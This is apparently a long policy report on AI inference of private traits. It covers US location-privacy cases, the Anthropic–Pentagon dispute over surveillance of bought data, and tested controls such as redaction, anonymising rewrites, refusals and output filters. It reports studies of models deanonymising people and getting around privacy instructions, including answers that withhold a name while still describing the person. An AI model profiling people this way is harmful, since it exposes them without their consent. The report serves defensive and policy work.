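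That phrase has a limited scope. The agents' error was taking the readings, and reasoning from them afterwards did not correct it. The Court did not hold that reasoning from lawfully obtained facts is itself a search.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a man suspected of robbing several shops. The government argued that the records only placed him within areas of up to four square miles, so it had to infer that he was near the shops. The Court rejected the idea, as it had in *Kyllo*, that relying on inference keeps an investigation from being a search. It noted that investigators could combine the records with other information to deduce his movements. By five votes to four, it held that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search and generally required a warrant. The Court therefore protected the records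 partly because of what the government could infer from them.

A federal appeals court went further in 2021, in a case about planes that photographed Baltimore for the police. People appeared in the pictures only as dots. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) recounts the judges' reasoning that a few points from someone's movements are almost always enough to identify them. The court held that using the pictures was a search.

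*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended *Carpenter* to short periods. After the robbery of a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to search its records for phones within 150 metres of the building. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Google's Location History feature could locate a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. Google gradually narrowed the results and gave police three names, including Okello Chatrie's, along with about two hours of his location data.

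The Court held 6–3 that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected the arguments that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning the feature on. Even a brief record, she wrote, can reveal something very private. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law, Chatrie's conviction will probably stand because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google now stores this history on users' phones, but many other apps still collect location data.

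### What the cases leave open about bought data

Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, but government agencies often buy them instead. Just Security reports that agencies apply *Carpenter* only to records that the government compels a company to hand over. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main statute on access to digital records, also does little to limit these purchases, because it covers providers of communications and computing services but not data brokers.

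The purchases are large. Just Security cites a report that the US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology say the Defense Intelligence Agency bought phone location data and kept the American data in a separate database, which analysts could search only with internal approval. The agency said in 2021 that it had given this approval five times in two and a half years, which suggests some voluntary restraint.

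The government's best argument is that it would be odd to forbid an agency to buy what any advertiser can buy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has also suggested that the seller may be able to consent to the sale. The comparison with advertisers is incomplete, though, because the government can arrest people. The office's 2022 report on commercial data also included a good answer to it, which is that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had the same effect.

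*Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend but does not rule it out. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that the majority had given people a protected interest in any sensitive information about them that other companies collect and own (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). If he is right, it is hard to see why that interest should disappear when the information is sold. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, which was that Chatrie's location history belonged to him, like a diary. Under that reasoning, a court could ask what right a broker has to sell someone else's location history, but no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion.

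Even if a court required warrants for data purchases, a second gap would remain. Suppose an agency lawfully obtains phone location records with no names attached. Two years later, without obtaining any new records, it installs a model that can identify the phones' owners and infer which of them attend a mosque. If only obtaining data can be a search, the new model doesn't change the agency's constitutional position.

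Some case law supports treating the analysis of data as a separate event from its collection. Agron Hasbajrami, a New York man convicted of trying to support terrorists, challenged the FBI's searches of messages the government had already collected under a foreign intelligence law. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching stored messages can require its own constitutional justification, even if the government collected them lawfully. A trial judge later ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant. The case concerned private messages rather than bought records, but its reasoning could apply when a model analyses old data in a new way.

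### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 this gap in the law became central to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

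The disagreement over surveillance was largely about data the government can lawfully buy. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyse bulk commercial data about Americans, such as their locations and browsing histories.

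This is a strange place to draw the line, because foreign intelligence collection also captures many Americans' private messages. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology support Anthropic but admit that the distinction raises questions about what Anthropic means by mass surveillance. One possible defence is that FISA at least provides a court and some statutory limits, which commercial purchases lack.

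Anthropic's main argument was about inference. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that AI can turn scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that if this was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. Anthropic also thought Claude was unsuitable for the work because it might gather more about Americans than the user intended. Just Security supports the wider argument with recent deanonymisation results, such as agents matching pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles.

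The Pentagon's chief technology officer answered that no extra restriction was needed, because the law and the department's own policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides could be right under their own definitions. The government does not count buying commercial data as surveillance, so it can promise to obey every ban on mass surveillance and still have an AI system build profiles of people from the movements of millions of phones.

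The Pentagon had a better argument about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could have a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that the military faces uncertainty if a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system it depends on. Many people who dislike mass surveillance would also prefer that Congress, rather than a company, set the limits. But Congress has not set them, and the Pentagon did not have to buy Claude. The restriction also gave Anthropic less control than the word "veto" suggests. According to the court's order, it existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department was using the model.

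### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed all lawful uses and listed laws, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA, the department would follow when handling private information. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it was adding a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the new terms, the ban included deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data.

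On paper, this addresses the problem much better than a promise to obey the law, because it explicitly mentions purchased data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology describe how agencies buy huge datasets to learn about foreigners, treat the inclusion of Americans as unintended, and then keep and search their records anyway. An agency could similarly ask a model to find everyone in a dataset with links to a foreign group and receive the names of thousands of Americans. Whether the agency had deliberately monitored them would be open to interpretation, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

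In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three of its rivals to ask whether they let government customers analyse commercial location and browsing data. This was more useful than asking whether they allow mass surveillance, because the definition of mass surveillance is disputed. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

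### Where the litigation stands

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

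Anthropic has won one case and, so far, lost the other. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the first statute. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

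Both cases are about how the government treated a supplier, so neither is likely to settle what it may infer from data it buys. Even if Anthropic wins outright, the Pentagon can still use another company's model on the same records.

### Federal rules on commercially available information

Intelligence agencies have some rules of their own for commercially available information, meaning data about people that anyone, including the government, can buy. A 2024 framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls for extra protection when a dataset is "sensitive". That depends on whether it contains a substantial volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal volume of data on activities that establish someone's "pattern of life" over an extended period. The safeguards include limiting access, requiring written approval and deleting Americans' details.

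The "pattern of life" test is close to a test of inference, because it depends on what the data reveal as well as what they contain. But each agency decides for itself what counts as a substantial volume or a pattern, and which safeguards to apply. The framework also does not address whether language models make some of those safeguards less effective. For example, deleting names from a dataset gives little protection if a model can work them out. To apply the framework properly, an agency would have to retest its datasets with each new model, because a model in 2026 might find a pattern in records where an analyst in 2024 found none.

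Older military rules are looser. Under a 2016 Defense Department manual cited by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, anything the public can get by subscription or purchase is "publicly available". State privacy laws exempt public information partly because people have chosen to reveal it, but the manual's definition also covers records that people may not know exist.

President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in 2024, with a framework of safeguards. Just Security considered them an important step but thought they relied too heavily on agencies to supervise themselves. President Trump replaced both on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and with laws that protect Americans' privacy, but leaves the details to a policy framework due in September 2026. A general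 instruction to follow privacy law changes very little for bought data, because hardly any privacy law applies to it.

### Bills to restrict government purchases

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. As of July 2026, similar proposals were pending, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, supports that bill and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Either bill would restrict data purchases and limit warrantless searches for Americans in foreign intelligence databases.

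Supporters hoped to attach these reforms to the renewal of FISA's Title VII, which contains the government's main powers to collect foreigners' communications. That title expired on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) presented this as an opportunity, because Congress generally treats renewal as essential. But the expiry put less pressure on Congress than an immediate end to surveillance would have, since surveillance approved in March could continue until about March 2027. In an essay that June, Amodei also called for an end to warrantless data purchases, arguing that AI makes mass analysis of the data far more revealing.

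The bills would restrict inference indirectly, by reducing the data available for it. This would help a great deal, because a model cannot deduce someone's religion from location records that an agency does not have. But agencies could still analyse records obtained with a warrant and posts that anyone can read. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have already bought access to a tool that maps social media users' connections and estimates their attitudes from what they write. A ban on buying location data would not stop them from running a stronger model over the same posts.

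## Choosing controls on inference and checking that they work

Even when the law covers an inference, the assistant can still make it, so the employer needs its own controls. The employer can limit what the assistant reads, what it says, or what managers do with its answers. Each control makes the assistant less useful in some way and misses some inferences.

### Holding and joining less data

An assistant cannot draw conclusions from records it never receives. The employer could show it when people are busy but not why, or keep expense claims in a separate system so that nothing can combine them with calendars. Withholding records works best against inferences that need a lot of evidence. For example, Lermen and colleagues' system rarely linked a film fan's two sets of posts when they had only one film in common. It works badly for traits that a handful of messages reveal, as they often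 do with gender.

The web is also a source of data, so switching off web search makes it harder for AI models to identify people, but it does not remove the risk. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 invented interviews around the public details of real people and asked AI models to name those people. With web search, the best models identified about 48 per cent. Without it, three openly available models still identified 15 to 28 per cent from memory.

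Organisations may be able to give up more data than they expect. Biega and Finck (2021) argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that data-driven systems could use much less data than they do. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* that GPT-5 did its tasks equally well with 85.7 per cent redaction, while smaller open models tolerated less. When models had to predict what to cut, they kept too much, often making a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. The tasks were chats and exam-style questions, however, whereas an assistant that books meetings needs exact names and times.

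To check this control, the assessor tests how well the system can infer pregnancy from all the records, then repeats the test with each source removed. The control has failed if the score stays well above chance. That could easily happen with a calendar that shows only busy times, because it would still show the employee as busy every fourth Thursday morning.

### Rewriting text to hide traits

If the assistant needs the text itself, software can alter it first. Standard anonymisation tools find and mask names, places, dates and similar items. When Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a Microsoft tool in 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to about 55 per cent, although they had set the tool to remove every place it detected. One of their examples contains no place name to mask, but the writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams.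 That was an incident in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) also uses language models to defend against inference. One model reads the text, guesses the writer's traits and explains which clues it used. A second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The two repeat this until the first model can no longer guess or they reach a fixed number of rounds. On real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the traits correctly before anonymisation. Microsoft's anonymisation tool reduced this to 66.3 per cent, and five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 reduced it to 41.6 per cent. Rewriting without the first model's explanations left accuracy about ten percentage points higher.

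The method hides precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city 1.3 per cent of the time but the country 46 per cent of the time. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment. If 10,000 staff each wrote 50 messages a day, running one round on each message could cost $17,500 a day, though open models would be cheaper.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that also picks out the individual words that most influence a model's guess. It reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of invented comments from 71 to 27 per cent, which was no better than the 2024 method. On the SynthPAI profiles, it left accuracy at 34 per cent, compared with 42 for the 2024 method. In a test with an older model, accuracy on location fell from 74 to 7 per cent, but accuracy on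 income fell only from 51 to 41. Traits with few possible values are hard to hide because a guess is often right anyway.

These methods also depend on knowing what to hide. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated texts about invented Americans and counted a person as re-identified if a model recovered something like a phone number, or enough traits to narrow the search to fewer than five people. When the texts stated the details plainly, the 2024 method cut re-identification from 100 per cent to 2 per cent with an exact list of details to remove, to 44 per cent with an incomplete list, and to 56 per cent with a generic one. An assessor who has already listed the worrying inferences can therefore get much more out of this control. When the texts only implied the details, the ordinary tools barely helped, lowering average re-identification from 32 to 28 per cent.

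Wen and Li made the most recent comparison of defences. They used 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, so the success rate before any defence is much higher than for the full set.

| Defence | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar items | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks picks out | 35.1% |
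| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leaving the text alone but telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The averages cover 12 combinations of model and settings, and they make the defences look stronger than they are, because someone is exposed if any one model succeeds. After masking, 85.3 per cent of the people were still identified by at least one combination. False details stopped every model for only 44 of the 143 people. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. False details can also lead an attacker to an innocent person, and they would make a calendar useless.

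### Leaving the rewriting to staff

The employer could instead advise staff to be careful about what they write. Wang and Feamster's study suggests this would not work well. They showed each of 240 participants four short texts from a set of 32 taken from SynthPAI. Most of the 32 were chosen because a model could infer just one of eight traits from them. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They then learned what the model could infer and rewrote the text to hide it.

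On average, participants spotted the right trait 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random ratings. Location was the easiest to spot, at 67 per cent, and occupation the hardest, at 21 per cent. After learning which trait to hide, participants hid it in only 28 per cent of their rewrites, while ChatGPT, given the same information, hid it in 50 per cent. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, had a success rate of 24 per cent when it used placeholders and 12 per cent when it used more general words, counting only the texts in which it found something to change.

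People mostly failed because they changed the wording and kept the clue. One text said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which did not help, while ChatGPT removed the driving. But ChatGPT failed on a ghost story about the Residenz in Munich, where it wrote "a famous palace" and kept the executed monarch. A participant hid the city by writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story spot".

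In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked 37 per cent of the time. Making details more general worked 67 per cent of the time, and adding ambiguity 71 per cent. Wang and Feamster tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the figures are useful for comparing approaches but too high as success rates. Participants might have tried harder if they had been protecting their own secrets, but employees, unlike the participants, aren't told which trait their messages reveal.

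### What rewriting costs

The detail that allows an inference is often the reason someone wrote the text. Anyone who wants to visit the haunted palace needs to know that it is in Munich. The employee's request that a colleague take over her long-haul trip in May is evidence that she is pregnant, but the colleague cannot help if software has removed the trip or the month. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about online forums, where the details that identify people also make the discussion worth reading.

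Anonymising text with a language model damages it less than masking does. In Staab and colleagues' 2024 study, 50 people rated samples of anonymised text. GPT-4's rewrites scored 0.73 out of 1 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.47 for Microsoft's masking tool. Participants said they would have used 93 per cent of the rewrites in an online conversation, but only 37 per cent of the masked texts. This is a fairly undemanding test, however, because a Reddit comment can lose a detail without any practical consequences.

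A test of rewriting therefore needs two parts. The assessor gives the rewritten text to the strongest available model, with web search, and checks whether it can still infer the trait. The people who need the text then try to do their work with it. The control has failed if the model can still infer the trait or if the people cannot do their work. The test needs repeating as models improve, because Staab and colleagues cannot guarantee that their rewrites would withstand a more capable model. An employer can rewrite its internal files again when a better model appears, but it cannot recall a text it has published.

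### Training models to refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to profile or identify people, and an organisation can add its own instructions. In 2023, models refused between 0 and 10.7 per cent of Staab and colleagues' requests, depending on the developer. Google's models refused most often, but many of those refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

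Refusals have since become more common but remain inconsistent. Krčo and colleagues report that GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes, yet it usually answered in Du and colleagues' experiments. The models Wen and Li tested mostly complied. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named 95 per cent of the people in the 143 interviews, but none once Wen and Li told it to protect privacy. The same instruction cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate from 97 to 50 per cent but did not reduce Llama 4 Maverick's, which went from 43 to 48 per cent. An employer that changes the model behind its assistant therefore cannot assume that its old instructions will still work.

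Determined people can often get around a refusal. Refusals are still worth having, because they have few drawbacks and most managers who ask about a likely absence are probably curious rather than determined. The main drawback is that the assistant may also refuse reasonable requests, such as an employee's question about her own maternity leave. The assistant must also refuse the same question about everyone, because refusing only for employees it infers are pregnant would reveal who they are.

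To test refusals, an assessor should put each question in several ways and count a person as exposed if any answer reveals the trait.

### Filtering answers and keeping logs

A filter can check each answer before the manager sees it. Searching for forbidden words isn't enough, because an answer can reveal a trait without naming it, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. A better filter would have a second model try to infer the trait from each answer, and would block the answer if the model succeeded. Running the second model adds to the cost of every answer, and the filter will block some harmless ones.

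Even when a model withholds a name, it may have already identified the person or may describe them well enough for others to do so. After Wen and Li added their privacy instruction, the models withheld the name in 989 cases. In 58 per cent of these, they still described the person in some detail. One answer gave a researcher's field, job and two institutions, which would be enough to find the person with a search. In 37 per cent of the 989 cases, the model had already found the name on the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but it had retrieved the right person's name for 62 per cent of the interviews. An auditor who read only its answers would have given it a perfect score. Auditors should therefore read the searches as well, particularly since searching for an employee's name with "maternity" would itself reveal the suspicion to another company.

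Logs can deter managers and help an investigator find out what happened, but they do not prevent an inference. A log that records "probably pregnant" is also a new sensitive record, so few people should be able to open it and the employer should delete it quickly. AI companies can also monitor use, though Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will catch much deanonymisation, because so much of it looks like ordinary work. They also suggest limiting how fast people can collect data from a platform. The employer could similarly limit how many people a manager can ask about at once.

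Some people care more about who receives an inference than about whether it exists. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were more often curious than distressed, but much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps using the inferences than with the AI provider using them. Some wanted a wrong inference corrected or deleted, while others accepted a correct one as long as it wasn't passed on. It therefore makes sense to have separate controls for forming, storing and sharing inferences. The sample was small, though, and no participant was judging what a manager might learn.

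An assessor tests a filter by asking people and a second model to guess the trait from the answers the filter let through. To test a log, the assessor asks a few forbidden questions and checks whether the log's reviewer notices them.

### Limiting what a trained model is for

Suppose a hospital trains a model, with patients' consent, to detect depression from their speech. An employer then obtains the model and runs it on recordings of job interviews. The patients' data may never have left the hospital, so rules about that data do little to protect the applicants.

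In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose tying trained models to a purpose, as European law already ties personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them. Developers would have to state a model's purpose when they train it, and nobody could use the model for anything else. The rule would also protect people who were never in the training data, which differential privacy does not do.

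This would work well for the depression model, which has one obvious purpose and several obvious abuses. It is harder to apply to the general language model behind the employer's assistant. Nobody trained that model to detect pregnancy, and a purpose as broad as "assisting users" excludes almost nothing. The limit would have to apply to the assistant itself, which the employer could restrict to booking meetings and drafting messages. The drawback is that even harmless, useful new applications need approval.

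The purpose limit has failed if the logs show managers using the assistant for staffing decisions. An assessor can also test the limit by making such a request. If the assistant answers it, the limit is stated but not enforced.

### Forbidding a use whatever the method

A contract or law can instead ban the harmful act, regardless of how anyone arrived at the information. Laws against pregnancy discrimination work this way, so they do not go out of date when a better model appears. They also do not restrict the assistant's useful functions.

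Bans on certain uses of AI are hard to enforce. An employee who loses a project has to suspect the reason and then prove it. A company that supplies a model may not be able to see how its customer uses it, as Anthropic could not at the Pentagon, so a contract needs a right to inspect logs as well as a prohibition. A ban on discrimination also doesn't address the loss of privacy itself.

Testing what the system can infer cannot show whether such a ban is working, because the ban leaves that capability intact, so the assessor has to look at decisions. Few employees are pregnant at any time, so real promotion records might take years to reveal a pattern. A quicker check is to give managers invented staff files, some with clues to a pregnancy and others identical except for those clues, and compare who they choose for a long project.

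### Controls for the employer's assistant

The employer should start by limiting the data the assistant can access when a manager uses it. The assistant should get colleagues' busy times without event titles, and only those messages and claims that the manager has sent, received or approved. The employee's own assistant can still read her full calendar to book her meetings. Permission rules would enforce these limits, but the employer would base them on tests of what the records reveal in combination, not only on which records a manager may open. Managers would no longer be able to search the whole firm's messages, which some will miss.

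Rewriting is a poor choice for everyday messages because colleagues need the details. It suits the staff survey better, since managers need to know what the complaints are about but not how each person worded them. The other controls should catch what these two miss.

| Control | Retest that would show it has failed |
|---|---|
| Managers' assistant sees busy times and their own correspondence only | A strong model still picks out pregnant employees from those records |
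| A language model rewrites survey comments | The assistant matches volunteers' rewritten comments to their names |
| The assistant answers questions about absence from approved leave only | Any wording produces a prediction or a ranking |
| A privacy officer reviews a short-lived log of questions and searches | The officer misses questions that the assessor planted |
| Staff policy forbids using a suspected pregnancy in any decision | Managers avoid the invented employees whose files contain clues |

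For the main retest, suppose the assessor has old records donated by 40 women who were pregnant at the time and 160 women of similar ages who were not, including some who had regular hospital appointments. The comparison group is all women because the assistant could otherwise do well just by leaving out the men. The assessor asks the assistant, as a manager would, for the 40 people most likely to be away in autumn. A random selection would include about eight of the pregnant women, and more than 12 only about one time in 40, so more than 12 is good evidence of a leak. A lower number is reassuring but doesn't rule out a weak leak.

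If the assistant refuses to produce a list, the assessor should give the same records to a strong model that has no such instruction. If that model finds 30 of the 40, the records still reveal the pregnancies and only the refusal is protecting these women. The employer should then cut the data further, and repeat both tests whenever it changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool or source of records.

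## Deciding whether inference tests should be a separate duty

No law expressly requires the employer to run these tests. The employer also can't look up what the leading models can infer about people, because the developers of those models rarely publish this information.

### What developers test before release

AI developers publish a "system card" with each major model to report the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages on subjects from biological weapons to the model's welfare. None of its headings concerns what the model can infer about people. The closest test covers "tracking and surveillance". In it, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers a conversation towards something harmful, and Anthropic reports the share of conversations in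 which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In a similar test on influence operations, one of the harmful aims is profiling dissidents and activists.

These scores measure what a model is willing to do. A model that refuses every request to profile someone could still be very good at profiling, and a manager's question about who might be away in autumn doesn't look like a request for surveillance. Anthropic does test ability in other areas. To test how well its model could run a covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic could test inference in the same way.

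Willingness to help with surveillance can also increase from one model to the next. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on the tracking and surveillance test when it ran without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat app. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model had also got worse on the same subject. Mowshowitz's review of the next release's card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has no heading on privacy or inference, but this is only weak evidence about the card's contents because the review concentrates on what is new.

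OpenAI also gives inference about people little attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company filtered the model's training data to reduce personal information, which helps against leaks of memorised data but not against inference. However, one of OpenAI's safety tests does measure inference, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. The company gives the model conversations in which no single message shows that the user may be planning self-harm or violence, but the whole conversation does, and scores whether the model notices and responds safely. The employer's assistant would infer a pregnancy in much the same way, from clues that mean little separately.

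The companies' safety frameworks, which determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, concentrate on catastrophes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that could pose "severe risk". The thresholds that Anthropic updated in its *Risk Report* (2026) concern automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists hallucinations, jailbreaks and occasional slowness among the model's limitations, and refers readers to an earlier card for others. It is reasonable to worry more about a pandemic than about an employer that learns who is pregnant, which is a reason to put inference tests outside these frameworks but not to omit the tests altogether.

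OpenAI used to test inference about people more directly. Its GPT-4 system card in March 2023 reported that the model could connect a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code and explain how. The card warned that someone could combine the model with outside data to try to identify people. Later that year OpenAI tested a version that could read images, measuring how well it could name the city in a photograph. It also tested whether the model would identify celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees from pictures, and reported that the model refused more than 98 per cent of the time.

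In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o would guess a speaker's traits from a recording. The model was supposed to hedge when asked about an accent and decline to guess traits like religion or intelligence. OpenAI called such guesses "ungrounded" because a voice does not reveal those traits. The model did as intended 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an early version. Most of these tests measured refusals, and the "ungrounded" category does not cover conclusions that the evidence supports.

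### What official guidance says

The clearest warning comes from NIST AI 600-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 profile of generative AI risks. It says that a model may combine information from different sources to infer sensitive facts that were not in its training data and the user did not disclose, and that even a wrong inference can harm someone. Most of the tests it suggests check for leaks, such as whether a model outputs its training data or reveals personal information, though some cover tracking people's locations. Developers are not required to follow the profile.

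The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Privacy appears only among the wider concerns a developer should consider when looking for further risks. A developer could therefore test what its model can infer under the code, but could also decide the risk is not serious enough to include.

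The International AI Safety Report, which governments commission from a large group of scientists, had a section on privacy in its first full edition in January 2025, and noted that people could use AI to infer sensitive facts about others. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to newer risks and has no privacy section.

Mireshghallah and Li found a similar imbalance in privacy research, where memorisation and protecting users' conversations got most of the attention. This imbalance and developers' neglect probably reinforce each other, because a developer can more easily add a standard test to its system card than invent one.

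### Three proposals

In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would make organisations justify particular inferences that are "high-risk", meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

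The employer could hardly justify using calendars to predict pregnancy, so the proposal would rightly rule this out. But an organisation justifies only the inferences it plans to draw, and an employer that bought its assistant to arrange meetings may never consider pregnancy. The reliability requirement also needs care, because a more accurate list of pregnant employees would satisfy it better while exposing those employees more.

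In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) argues that privacy law concentrates on the relationship between a person and whoever collects her data, and neglects the organisations that process data to draw inferences. Those organisations may have no dealings with the people affected. Clearview AI, for example, copied photographs from other companies' websites and had no dealings with the people whose photographs it took. She therefore wants the law to govern the relationships among collectors, processors and people.

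In a Jotwell review of a 2021 draft of her article, Paul Ohm describes some rules this could lead to. Regulators might look harder at mergers that give a company more computing power. Facebook might have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, to stop Clearview from copying its pages. The Federal Trade Commission might act against websites that prohibit such copying but fail to detect it.

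These measures suit a company like Clearview, which needed billions of photographs and its own software, better than they suit the employer. The employer already holds the records and can rent a model that someone else trained, so a merger rule would not affect it. The rule on copying also faces a legal obstacle, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that copying public web pages probably does not violate the hacking law. But the focus on relationships between companies is useful, because working out what the assistant will infer takes both the developer's knowledge of the model and the employer's knowledge of the records.

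Ogbogu proposes directly overseeing models' ability to make inferences. Organisations that use large AI models "at scale" would have to audit whether those models can infer people's demographic, financial, political, health or behavioural characteristics from ordinary interactions. They would also publish impact assessments on the extent of sensitive inference, the risk of discrimination and possible misuse. Independent reviewers would check the assessments, which would be legally enforceable and continue throughout the system's life. Ogbogu would also extend privacy law to inferred data, but accepts that this is insufficient because a model may produce an inference that nobody stores.

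This comes closest to what the employer needs, since an audit would find the pregnancy inference even if nobody had planned it. The essay does not specify how large an organisation has to be, how accurate an inference must be before it matters, or what should happen when an audit finds one. Wachter and Mittelstadt's questions could be used to decide the last of these. If an audit finds that the assistant can predict pregnancy, the employer would have to justify allowing it or prevent it.

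### Whether inference can be tested apart from reasoning

Noticing a pregnancy in someone's messages takes much the same ability as noticing that a client is unhappy or that a project is running late, so a developer cannot remove one skill and keep the others. Testing inference separately may also seem pointless if scores simply rise with a model's general ability.

Developers already test abilities that they can't separate from general skill. Anthropic says any hacking ability Claude Sonnet 5 shows probably comes from its general capabilities rather than targeted training, but it still ran four hacking evaluations on the model and chose safeguards accordingly. Measuring general ability is also an unreliable substitute for a direct test. When Desai and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote anonymous peer reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 was right more than twice as often as GPT-6.1 Sol.

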